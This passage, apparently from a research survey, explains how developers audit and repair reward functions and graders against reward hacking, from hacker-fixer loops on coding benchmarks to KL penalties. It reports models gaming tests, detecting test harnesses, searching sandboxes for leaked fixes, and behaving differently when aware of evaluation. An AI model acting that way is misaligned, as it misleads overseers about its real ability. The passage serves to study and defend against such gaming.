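On KernelBench, the loop seemed to work completely. Zhong and colleagues collected 15 exploit strategies from public reports and told Gemini 3.1 Pro to carry them out. It succeeded in 62% of attempts before the repairs and 0% after. The success rate of attacks without hints fell from 76% to 0%, and Claude Opus 4.7 did no better. The loop's hacker and fixer were both Gemini 3 Flash, a weaker model than either attacker.

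The zeros come from the grader of a single task, though all 100 tasks in the set share its design. Each model made 49 attempts without hints, and zero successes in 49 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%. Reinforcement learning may make many thousands of attempts, so it could find an exploit far rarer than that.

On KernelBench, the loop's final grader also accepted 0% of honest solutions. To save money, Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution, which did not use the standard function for loading custom code that the task's instructions recommend. When the fixers blocked this function along with the exploits, the reference solution still passed and nobody noticed. The researchers then asked the fixer to relax the defences that caused the problem, which brought acceptance back to 98% for Gemini and 92% for Opus and left the attack rates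 at zero.

Terminal Bench was much harder. On 77 tasks, this time with a real solver, the success rate of known exploits fell only from 50% to 39%. The success rate of attacks without hints fell further, from 39% to 17%, but the pass rate of honest solutions also fell, from 76% to 65%. In a task about debugging a statistical model, for instance, the fixer added a test that blocked faked results but also rejected solutions that legitimately improved the model.

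One reason for the difference is that most Terminal Bench tasks have their own tests, so repairing one task helps the others less. Another is that all eight known strategies for Terminal Bench involved tampering with the software or environment that the tests depend on, and it's hard to defend a grader that runs on a machine the attacker controls. A few tasks can't be repaired by editing the grader. One requires the agent to erase a file securely, but secure erasure and ordinary deletion look identical from inside the task's environment.

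### Moving the grader out of reach

Zeng and colleagues first isolate the grader. Their system runs a reference solution, records which files it changes, and then copies only files in those locations to a fresh machine for grading, so the agent can't modify the grader or the software it uses. The hacker-fixer loop then runs against the isolated grader for up to 15 rounds, and the fixer may also narrow the list of files to copy.

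The table gives Claude Opus 5's success rates per attempt with the original grader, the isolated grader, and the isolated grader after the loop. The hackers and fixers were weaker models from the GPT-5.6 family.

| Benchmark | No hints | Known exploits | Attacker reads the grader | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench (102 tasks) | 70% → 30% → 12% | 95% → 18% → 5% | 99% → 96% → 63% | 93% → 94% → 91% |
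| KernelBench (53 tasks) | 93% → 3% → 0% | 68% → 4% → 0% | 98% → 93% → 81% | 99% → 100% → 98% |
| SETA (155 tasks) | 90% → 63% → 35% | 99% → 39% → 16% | 99% → 95% → 74% | 95% → 96% → 90% |

Most of the protection against known exploits came from isolation. When Zeng and colleagues ran the loop on Terminal Bench without isolation, known exploits still succeeded in 82% of attempts. But isolation barely hindered attackers that could read the grader, because they could tailor their output to whatever the tests checked.

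The loop reduced those attacks, though with diminishing returns. On Terminal Bench, the first two rounds lowered the rate from 96% to 77%, and the next thirteen lowered it to 63%. Repeating the attack after each repair worked better than collecting up to 15 attacks on the isolated grader and repairing it once, which left the rate at 83%, or 73% if the developers also dropped the checks that protect honest solutions. Collecting all the attacks before the repair misses any attacks on the repair itself. In one task, the hacker disabled a function that the tests used to compare results, and when the fixer wrote a replacement, the next attack disabled that too.

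The 63% figure is the relevant one if the tests during training sit in a folder that the agent can open, as in *EvilGenie*. If the tests stay hidden, the first column is more relevant.

### Checking that an exploit is an exploit

In these audits, a language model decides whether an attack that passed the tests was a cheat. The researchers checked its verdicts by hand for the first 49 tasks with a reported exploit and found no errors. But such judges depend heavily on the attacker's written reasoning. When Bercovich and colleagues removed that reasoning, leaving only the commands and their results, the share of exploits a judge caught at a 5% false-alarm rate fell from 82% to 44%.

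Many coding tasks allow a better check. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. Each task has a set of tests and a reference fix, written by the project's developers. The attacker saw the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, and was told not to submit that fix. It proposed up to three patches for each task.

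Rajan tested the patches and compared each one that passed to the reference fix, first line by line. If the two differed, another model wrote a short program that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan ran it on both versions. A patch counted as an exploit only if it passed the tests and behaved differently from the reference fix on at least one input.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, at least one patch passed on 14 tasks. On three of them, every passing patch matched the reference fix or differed from it only trivially. That left 11 exploitable tasks, or 22.4%. The exploits included code that worked only for the exact file names in the tests, and code that behaved differently when it detected that a test was calling it.

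Rajan then repeated the attack with Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times with the excerpt from the reference fix and three times without it:

| Attacker | Exploitable tasks | Counting only inputs that the bug report describes |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, with excerpt | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5, with excerpt | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, without excerpt | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tasks and tests were the same in every row, so the exploitability rate depends on the attacker as well as the grader. It also depends on how many attempts the attacker makes. Each of the three runs with the excerpt found 28 or 29 exploitable tasks, but together they found 35. A finding that "22% of tasks are exploitable" therefore means little unless the report also states which attacker was used, what it could see and how many attempts it made.

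The last row is probably the best guide to training, since a policy doesn't have access to the reference fix. The right-hand column matters too, because a patch that differs from the reference fix may be a valid alternative. No person read the Sonnet 5.5 patches, but Rajan read the Sonnet 4 patches that passed, and counting only those that looked like cheats gives 8 of 49 tasks (16%).

Attackers without the excerpt often solved the task by accident. Of their 91 passing patches, 28 were the reference fix, compared with 6 of 141 from attackers who had the excerpt and could see what to avoid. If a bug has a short fix, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the right one. An audit that counted every passing patch as an exploit would mislabel these correct fixes.

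Repairs need the same check. Rajan had a language model write new tests to block the exploits, and 65 of the 105 that ran to a clear result (61.9%) failed on the correct fix. Some imported code from the wrong place, and at least one required the opposite of what the documentation described. Used in a reward, such tests would penalise correct answers. A language-model judge was little help in identifying the faulty tests. In one run it classed 7 of 8 exploitable tasks as repaired, but when Rajan ran the new tests on the reference fixes and the exploits, only 1 of the repairs worked.

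Some newer benchmarks have the same problem. After the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro V2 spent 404 hours repairing or retiring tasks, Rajan's attackers still found exploits in 23 of 100 sampled tasks. On DeepSWE, attackers could exploit 9 of 112 tasks, but several models reviewed 1,344 passing submissions from its leaderboard and marked only 12 as wrong. Models that aren't looking for exploits use them much less often than attackers do, at least before reinforcement learning rewards them for doing so.

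An attacker's failure to find an exploit doesn't prove that a grader is sound either. On a benchmark of scientific tasks, an agent with up to an hour per task failed to cheat on any of the 61 tasks it finished. Rajan also corrupted the correct outputs in simple ways, without using a language model, and submitted them. Of 40 graders, 5 accepted clearly wrong results. One of these checked only the number of rows in a table and its lowest value, so it gave full reward when the locations that the task asked for were missing. A developer could easily run this test on any grader that has a reference answer.

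### Training an attacker against a reward model

A reward model's flaws are patterns it scores too highly, such as length or agreement with the user, so researchers can't fix them by protecting test files or correcting a line of code. To find these patterns, they often train an attacker by reinforcement learning, with the reward model as its grader. This lets them study reward hacking in a model they will never release.

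Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train two networks against each other. The Hacker is a language model that tries to get high scores from a fixed reward model. The Auditor is a small classifier that looks at the reward model's internal activations for a response and estimates the probability A that the response is genuinely good. The Hacker maximises

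R(x, y) + λ ln A(x, y)

minus a KL penalty that keeps its text plausible. R is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, and λ sets how much evading the Auditor counts. When A is 0.9, the second term costs the Hacker about 0.1λ. When A is 0.1, it costs about 2.3λ. The Hacker therefore looks for exploits that the Auditor doesn't yet recognise, and the Auditor trains on what the Hacker finds.

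The Auditor also needs examples of good responses and exploits. The good responses are the ones people preferred in the reward model's training data. The exploits come from the Hacker's responses, but some of those may be good, so Beigi and colleagues rank them with a score S = (1 − C)G. G measures how far a Hacker response's reward exceeds that of the preferred response. C measures whether the two responses differ from a rejected one in the same direction inside the reward model.

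Suppose the preferred response scores 2, the rejected one 1 and the Hacker's 4. Then G = (4 − 2)/(2 − 1) = 2. If C is 0.2, S is 1.6, and the Hacker's response is probably an exploit. If C is 1, S is 0, because the Hacker's response looks like an ordinary improvement taken further.

Once the Auditor is ready, an ordinary policy trains on the reward R × A^γ, where R is the reward model's score and A is the Auditor's rating. The Auditor gave average ratings of 0.89 to 500 good responses and 0.21 to 500 exploits, two groups that the reward model could hardly tell apart. With γ = 2, a response rated 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward and one rated 0.21 keeps 4%.

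Beigi and colleagues compared this with adversarial training, the more direct approach of adding the attacker's discoveries to the reward model's training data. They tested two versions. Adv-RM, which Bukharin and colleagues published in 2025, looks for responses on which several reward models disagree and retrains on those. The other version retrains the reward model on the Hacker's responses. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from 2024:

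| Training | Sycophancy | Average length (tokens) | Cheating on code | Code that passes hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees. Both kinds of adversarial training helped, but training on the Hacker's responses helped more than training on Adv-RM's. Beigi and colleagues attribute the difference to errors that reward models share. Reward models that learned from the same data tend to overrate the same things, so looking for disagreement between them misses the exploits they share.

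They explain the Auditor's further advantage by saying that a retrained reward model is a one-time fix, which a policy can eventually get around. This explanation seems incomplete, because the Auditor is also fixed while the policy trains. The Auditor's access to the reward model's activations may matter more. The gated reward is still a proxy, and even with the Auditor, the policy cheated on code almost five times as often as it had before reinforcement learning.

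Exploits also spread between tasks more easily than defences did. Training a Hacker only on code raised its sycophancy rate from 36% to 59%. An Auditor trained on sycophancy could recognise exploits based on length, and one trained on length exploits could recognise sycophancy. But Auditors did little better than chance when transferring to or from code. A developer should therefore not expect an Auditor to catch a class of exploit that its Hacker never produced.

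All the models in this study had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The method needs access to the reward model's internals, so outsiders can't use it to audit a closed system.

### Planting flaws on purpose

With a real AI judge, nobody knows all the flaws, so it's hard to tell why training found one and missed another. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, a testbed in which the researchers choose the flaw. One judge scores each response against written criteria, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if the response has an irrelevant feature the researchers have picked. Training maximises the total, while the researchers record the first judge's score separately. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular format.

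Wang and colleagues planted each flaw in two sets of tasks, one on following instructions and one on health questions, and trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on each of the eight combinations. It learned the exploit in six. The onset, the point where the two scores separated and the feature became common among high-scoring responses, ranged from step 68 to step 478. On a health benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training with the clean judge, but 36.1 after training with a judge that rewarded self-praise.

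How soon an exploit appeared depended on whether its feature was already associated with good answers. Wang and colleagues measured this over the first 60 steps, before any exploit had appeared, using an odds ratio, which is the odds that a good response has the feature divided by the odds that a bad one has it. For self-praise, the ratio was between 0.5 and 0.6, and the exploit took more than 450 steps to appear. For words and blessings, the ratio was close to 1 in the runs that led to hacking, and the exploit appeared within about 120 steps. A plausible reason is that when a feature often occurs in good answers, training reinforces it by accident from the beginning.

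After that, exploits that were harder to produce spread more slowly. The format spread slowest. When Wang and colleagues asked the model for each feature directly, it produced the format 66% of the time and the other three at least 95% of the time. Changing the size of the bonus hardly affected the speed.

Six successful runs with one small model don't establish a general rule, but both measurements are easy enough to make early. If attackers find more flaws than a developer has time to repair, the ones to fix first are probably those that good answers already trigger and that the policy can easily produce.

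*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies the same idea to programmed graders. It plants two known flaws (a hidden solution and readable tests) in the 89 tasks of a revised Terminal Bench, so that software can reliably record their use. Developers could also plant flaws to test attackers. If an attacker finds only 12 of 20 planted flaws, it has probably missed a substantial share of the real ones too.

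### Whether an attack brings out the real behaviour

An audit of this kind assumes that the attacker is trying to cheat, which isn't always true. Bercovich and colleagues gave all three models the same instruction to cheat. In the final round, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task honestly in 42% of its attempts, GPT-5.4 in 9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2%. Opus may have been reluctant to cheat or may just have found the tasks easy. Either way, the honest attempts revealed nothing about the grader, so it makes sense to use attackers from more than one developer.

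The problem is worse when a developer doesn't ask for exploits and just watches whether a model uses them. peralice tested Claude Fable 5.2 in a honeypot, an environment built to tempt the model to cheat, and found that adding one line about benchmarking cut its cheating from 34% to 7%. peralice also ran Fable 5.2 on an ordinary benchmark task whose grader had a real flaw, and there it did cheat. peralice tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does, and has mainly become better at recognising honeypots.

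Anthropic's own tests provide similar evidence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge using the model's internal activations concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and had let this affect a choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that the report gives little information about how the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

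A model that realises it is being tested may behave better or worse. *models may behave worse when eval aware* describes tests in which Gemini realised that an environment was artificial and sometimes misbehaved more as a result. It often interpreted the situation as a hacking puzzle meant to be solved by unconventional methods.

Instructions can also either reduce or increase cheating. Kouremetis (*Every Model Cheats*, 2026) ran 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark and found that the strictest warning against cheating reduced it from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, but increased it in four of the models. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's infrastructure.

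Telling the attacker to cheat avoids part of this problem, because a model that has been asked to find exploits has less reason to behave well for observers. Such an attack tests whether the grader can be exploited. To estimate how often a policy will exploit it without being asked, a developer has to sample from that policy in the environment where it will train, with the same prompts and no mention of a test.

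## Repairing a reward, and why repair is never complete

When a designer or an AI attacker finds an exploit, the developer has to change the reward or the environment so that the exploit no longer earns extra reward. Developers have several standard repairs, and each works against some exploits but makes others possible.

### Caps, constraints and extra checks

The simplest repair is to cap the reward term that the exploit inflates. In the earlier example, each checkpoint gives 1 point and finishing gives 50. Circling until time runs out earns 100, while an honest run that passes 10 checkpoints and finishes earns 60. If the designer caps the checkpoint points at 20, circling for the whole episode earns only 20. But the agent can still beat an honest run by circling until it reaches the cap and then finishing, which earns 70. A cap of 10 would remove the gain from this detour, but on a longer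 course an honest agent would have no checkpoint reward to guide it after the tenth checkpoint.

Caps help most against rare but enormous errors. In one attack on KernelBench, the grader reported a speedup of almost 94,000 times. If the reward were the speedup, that attempt would outweigh every honest program in its batch. If the reward were capped at 10, the attempt would earn no more than a very good program. But it would still earn the maximum, and the agent would have no reason to turn a tenfold speedup into a twelvefold one.

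A second repair turns a weight into a hard constraint. In the earlier self-driving example, a crash penalty of 50 let the car make up for crashes with successful trips. The designer could instead maximise successful trips subject to a limit of one crash per 100,000. Then no number of successful trips can make up for breaking the limit.

The difficulty is then measuring whether the car stays within the limit. Even with no crashes, it would take about 300,000 trips to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 100,000. The car can also exploit the definition of a crash. If the definition covers only collisions that the car causes, stopping suddenly in traffic and being hit from behind doesn't count. A parked car also satisfies the limit, so the rest of the reward still has to make driving score higher than staying parked.

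Constraints work better when the environment can enforce them, for example by denying a coding agent write access to the test script. Then nobody has to measure how often the agent breaks them.

The third repair is to add a check for the exploit. *GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from reinforcement learning in which agents work in a simulated phone with apps such as email, messages and a calendar. A verifier checks every action that changes something against a list of correct actions. It requires an exact match for details such as which email the agent replied to, and uses a language-model judge for free text.

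In search tasks, the only such action is the message that gives the user the answer, so the reward depended heavily on the judge. The agent learned to fill this message with increasingly complex code. One message consisted mostly of nested conditional statements about calendar events and never named a contact, but the judge accepted it. Froger and colleagues then added a second judgement, on style, that was the same for every task. In follow-up experiments, this ended the exploit and prevented further reward hacking.

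The style check probably worked because the exploit needed text that looked nothing like a normal answer. A fluent wrong answer would be harder to stop this way. Two checks also give less protection than their separate error rates suggest. If one judge wrongly accepts 5% of bad answers, another accepts 10%, and their errors are independent, both will accept only 0.5%. But training reinforces answers that pass both checks, so bad answers that exploit the judges' shared errors become more common.

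Froger and colleagues also tested the verifier by altering correct action sequences and checking that its verdict changed only when it should. They note that this catches only behaviour someone has anticipated. They then compared the verifier with human labels on 450 attempts by various models, and 99% of the attempts it accepted were correct. This is a good result for a benchmark, but it doesn't show how the verifier would do against a policy trained to fool it, which is how the first version failed.

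### A progress bonus that an agent can't farm

Many exploits come from shaping rewards, and for these there is a repair with a mathematical guarantee.

In the classic case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point, earning reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

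Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form that a bonus must take to avoid this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states closer to success. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 by which the value of a reward shrinks with each step of delay. Moving to a better state earns a bonus, and moving back costs it again.

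To see why this can't change the best policy, add up the discounted bonuses over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels with the next, and so on. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). This depends only on the starting state, which the agent doesn't choose. Every policy's expected total therefore changes by the same amount, and their order stays the same. The guarantee also covers near-optimal policies, which matters because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

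Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the bicycle problem to four positions in a row followed by the goal. Each move between positions costs 1, and the last move, to the goal, earns 100. There is no discounting (γ = 1). A naive designer adds 3 for each move forward. The potential-based version gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal 9, so a forward move earns an extra 3 and a backward move loses 3. Riding to the fourth position and back to the first is this problem's version of a circle:

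| Behaviour | Original reward | With +3 for progress | With potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three moves forward | −3 | +6 | +6 |
| Three moves back | −3 | −3 | −12 |
| One full loop | −6 | +3 | −6 |
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |

With the naive bonus, every loop adds 3 points, so the agent does best by putting off the goal as long as possible. With potentials, each loop loses the agent 6 points, as it did before the designer added any bonus, but the agent still gets a bonus for each step forward.

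Ng and colleagues also proved that if the designer knows nothing else about the environment, this is the only form of bonus certain to leave the best policy unchanged. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* gives an intuitive reason why potentials are harmless. Some algorithms keep an estimate of the future reward for each action in each state. Adding the potentials to the initial estimates leads to the same updates as giving the bonus throughout training, so the bonus works like a first guess, which experience can correct.

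The guarantee is easy to lose at the end of an episode. If the agent in Klassen's example can give up at the fourth position, the sum stops there and the agent keeps the 9 points of potential. Its total is then +6, compared with 0 for giving up at the start. Under the original reward, giving up at the start is better, because the totals are −3 and 0. The designer can prevent this reversal by giving every possible ending the same potential.

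Engineers often don't use potentials. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, notes that most successes in robotics have relied on simpler bonuses without the guarantee. A more basic limit is that potentials preserve the best policy under the original reward, even if that policy is to edit the tests.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

All these repairs start from a known exploit. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) takes a more ambitious approach, treating the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants rather than as the definition of success. A designer usually writes a reward with certain situations in mind and checks that it works there, so it is good evidence of what the designer wants in those situations and poor evidence for others.

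The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. In symbols,

P(r̃ | r*) ∝ exp(η × E[r* | r̃])

where r̃ is the written reward and r* the true one. E[r* | r̃] is the average true reward of an agent that pursues r̃ in the training environment, and η is higher for a more competent designer. Bayes' rule then turns this around to give a probability for each candidate true reward, given the one the designer wrote.

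Suppose a robot gets 10 for reaching a target and loses 1 per step. It has trained on grass and dirt, and now it meets lava. A shortcut across one square of lava takes 5 steps, and a detour takes 9. The training environment had no lava, so the robot would have behaved the same there whether its reward valued a square of lava at −10, 0 or +10. If it had no earlier reason to prefer one of these values, they are equally likely. The shortcut is then worth a total of −5, 5 or 15, and the detour is worth 1. The shortcut is still better on average (5 against 1), so a robot that accounts for the uncertainty but maximises its average reward would cross the lava. To avoid this, the robot also has to be cautious, for example by choosing the route with the best worst case, which is the detour.

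Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds. Robots that optimized the reward as written often drove into the lava, while those that used the inference mostly avoided it. In one version, two sensors gave matching readings for every square during training, but on lava one gave the reading for the target and the other gave the reading for grass. The robot that used the inference went to a target where the two readings matched. The method also worked when the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements per square, though it did worse when the designer's reward relied on a classifier that had to label lava as something familiar.

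The robot's caution also makes it avoid good surprises. In the example, it gives up the shortcut even if a square of "lava" is really worth +10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest asking the designer in such cases. Their method also has to solve a planning problem during inference, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, and can't be expected to work unless one of the candidates is close to the true reward.

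The method also assumes that behaviour in the training environment is good, so it can only help with reward exploits that first appear in a new environment. If the training course already contains the lagoon where the boat can circle, the method treats circling as evidence that the designer wanted it, so it doesn't protect a developer who hasn't noticed the exploit.

A cautious robot needs a baseline against which to judge bad outcomes. In an initial comparison, the best baseline was the typical outcome in the training environment. With that baseline, an uncertain robot falls back on behaviour similar to what it did in training. This limits how far its behaviour can drift, much as a KL penalty does for a language model.

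### Habits that outlast the repair

A successful repair stops an exploit from earning reward. It doesn't remove the behaviour from a policy that has already learned it.

Coding tasks are the clearest example. Developers often build them by copying a real project and resetting it to the version just before a bug was fixed. Git, the software that stores the project's versions, may keep the later ones, including the fix. An agent can then look up the fix instead of working it out.

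Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, measured the effect of such leaks by sealing the Git history and restricting internet access. Claude Opus 4.8's score on a coding benchmark fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Some of the drop may come from losing legitimate internet use, such as reading documentation, but leaked answers probably explain much of it.

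*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) examines what models do after the leak is closed. Gui took 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. He removed all later versions from the Git storage and blocked the network. Nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, were each to attempt every task three times. They could read files but not change them.

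Nearly every model still looked for the answer. They usually began honestly and started searching when they got stuck. They looked first for later versions in the project's history, then for deleted versions in Git's internal storage, and finally for newer copies or hidden tests elsewhere on the machine. They rarely searched on the easier problems. Some models recognised that they were in a sandboxed benchmark and searched anyway.

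The count may be somewhat too high. Gui classifies listing the whole project history with a routine command as honest, but puts listing installed packages and libraries in the most severe category. One task was to fix a Linux kernel package so that it satisfies a dependency in Arch Linux, and an engineer doing that might well check what was installed. Searching Git's storage for deleted versions is harder to explain innocently.

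Gui attributes this shortcut to reinforcement learning in environments that leaked answers. That is plausible and would explain why different models use similar commands, but the study doesn't compare models trained with and without leaks. A model might also work out the trick from what it knows about Git.

If Gui is right, closing the leak may do little to remove the habit. A model that searches only when it is stuck would mostly have failed those tasks anyway. It gets a reward of 0 whether it searches or not, so training does little to make searching less likely unless developers also penalise the attempts they detect. The habit then remains in the policy, and the model could use it in the next environment with a leak. Gui points out that on a developer's own computer, the same search could reach other projects and stored passwords.

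### Why no repair can be final

In practice, repairs are partial. Shihab and colleagues tested several mitigations in games and simulated control tasks and cut the frequency of reward hacking by at most 54.6% under controlled conditions. They found the trade-offs harder to manage in realistic settings, partly because agents adapted.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect this. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Joar Skalse and colleagues, gives a formal definition. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected totals of a policy π under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

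J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If J₁ is the proxy, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If no switch between two policies in the set does this, the pair of reward functions is unhackable.

A pair of rewards is obviously unhackable if the two rank all policies identically, or if at least one is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same score. Skalse and colleagues proved that no other pairs are unhackable when the set of policies includes all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random). A proxy useful for training must therefore rank every possible policy exactly as the true reward does. Otherwise, some change of policy will raise one reward and lower the other.

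The proof relies on expected reward being linear. A policy's expected total reward is a sum over states and actions, in which the reward for each action in each state is multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy takes that action there. Each policy is therefore a point in the space of these counts, and each reward function gives a direction in which its total rises. If two reward functions have different directions, some small step raises one total and lowers the other. Any set of policies that fills a volume of the space contains policies at both ends of such a step.

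For example, of three policies for fixing a bug, policy A fixes it completely, B fixes part of it and tells the user what remains, and C does nothing useful. The proxy is whether all the tests pass.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: complete fix | 10 | 1 |
| B: partial fix | 4 | 0 |
| C: nothing useful | 0 | 0 |
| A 20% of the time, otherwise C | 2 | 0.2 |

If only A, B and C are possible, the proxy is unhackable. It ranks A above the others, as the true reward does, and scores B and C equally, so it never ranks the worse of two policies higher. But if the agent can also choose randomly between A and C, it can switch from B to the mixed policy in the last row. This raises the proxy reward from 0 to 0.2 and halves the true reward, even though none of the original three policies is an exploit and the tests have no bug.

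The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A tiny disagreement between the proxy and the true reward about two policies that training would never reach is enough to make the pair hackable. The definition also counts behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change, although training for clean dishes is unlikely to find it. The theorem therefore shows that reward hacking is possible under almost any proxy, but not that it will happen or that it will be serious if it does.

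Even so, it applies to a repaired reward as much as to the original. A cap, a new check or a better weight produces another proxy, which is also hackable unless it ranks all policies perfectly.

Skalse and colleagues proved an exception for finite sets of policies, which allow unhackable pairs of rewards that are neither trivial nor identical in their rankings, as with A, B and C. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of this result by adding the condition that the policies' points must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, two non-trivial rewards must rank them either the same way or in opposite ways.

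Restricting the set of policies doesn't always help. The impossibility result still holds if the set contains only policies whose proxy reward is close to the maximum, so training the policy better doesn't solve the problem. It also holds for policies that are almost deterministic, because both sets still fill some volume in the space of policies.

However, removing a bad policy can make a hackable proxy unhackable without changing the reward function. Suppose a fourth policy, D, edits the tests and gets a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of −5. Adding D to A, B and C makes the proxy hackable, because switching from B to D raises the proxy reward from 0 to 1 while the true reward falls from 4 to −5. If the developer then makes the test script read-only, D is no longer possible and the proxy is unhackable again.

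A developer can remove D this way only after learning about it. To guard against undiscovered exploits, the developer needs a restriction that doesn't depend on knowing what they are, such as keeping the policy close to a reference policy. If the reference policy rarely edits tests, every policy that edits them most of the time is far from it, so a limit on distance excludes all such policies. Skalse and colleagues similarly conclude that developers must limit the possible policies or the optimisation to prevent reward hacking, unless they give up on optimising rewards.

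Limiting the distance from a reference policy can reduce the possible loss in true reward. Policies that are close enough together behave almost alike, so if the true reward has a limited range, moving from one to another can't lower it by much. But the theorem doesn't prove that such a limit makes a proxy safe. The policies within the limit still fill a volume, so the proxy will rank some of them in the wrong order. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired reward is unhackable, but only relative to a set of two policies, the reference policy and the best policy under the repaired reward.

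## How a KL penalty changes what training aims for

Ordinary reinforcement learning aims for the highest proxy reward, however strange the behaviour that earns it. A KL penalty puts a price on departing from the reference policy, so a departure pays only if it raises the reward by more than it costs. For a single prompt, training then maximises

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy in training, π_ref is the reference policy, r(y) is the proxy reward for response y, and β sets the size of the penalty. With many prompts, the objective is the average of this expression over all of them.

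Developers usually build the penalty into the reward. The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so subtracting it has the same effect as replacing each response's reward with

r(y) − β ln [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

The penalty subtracts 2.3β from the reward for a response that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy, and adds 2.3β for one that has become a tenth as likely. When training starts, the two policies are identical, so the penalty is zero for every response, including exploits. It lowers the reward for an exploit only when the trained policy produces that exploit more often than the reference policy does.

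### Where the idea comes from

The objective comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises its reward while staying close to a given policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied it to a neural network that had learned to write melodies by predicting the next note. They kept a fixed copy of the network as the reference and trained another copy with rewards for following rules of music theory. They wanted the trained copy to stay close to the original because handwritten rewards often "cannot be fully trusted". Listeners found the resulting melodies more pleasing than the original network's.

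*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used the penalty on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with a reward model trained on human comparisons. The penalty was partly meant to keep the policy's text within the range where the reward model was valid. In some tasks, people judged only the style of a passage, such as how happy it sounded, so training also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

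The KL penalty kept the text fluent even when the reward was completely wrong. During one overnight run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward but left the pull towards natural language in place. Raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write nothing else, whatever the prompt, and it wrote fluently. A KL penalty preserves the reference policy's general behaviour, but it doesn't detect whether the reward points in the right direction.

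OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models with a KL penalty intended to limit over-optimisation of the reward model, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The reference policy was the model after supervised training on human demonstrations. OpenAI applied the penalty to each token (a word or part of a word). A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the token penalties add up to the penalty for the whole response.

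A KL penalty is still the most popular way to restrain training on human preferences, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). It is less standard when a program checks the answers. Li, Pandey and Chen note in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) that such training often uses a small penalty or none.

### The policy that maximises the penalised reward

The best policy under this objective has a simple formula. The derivation, which Lambert also gives, takes four steps:

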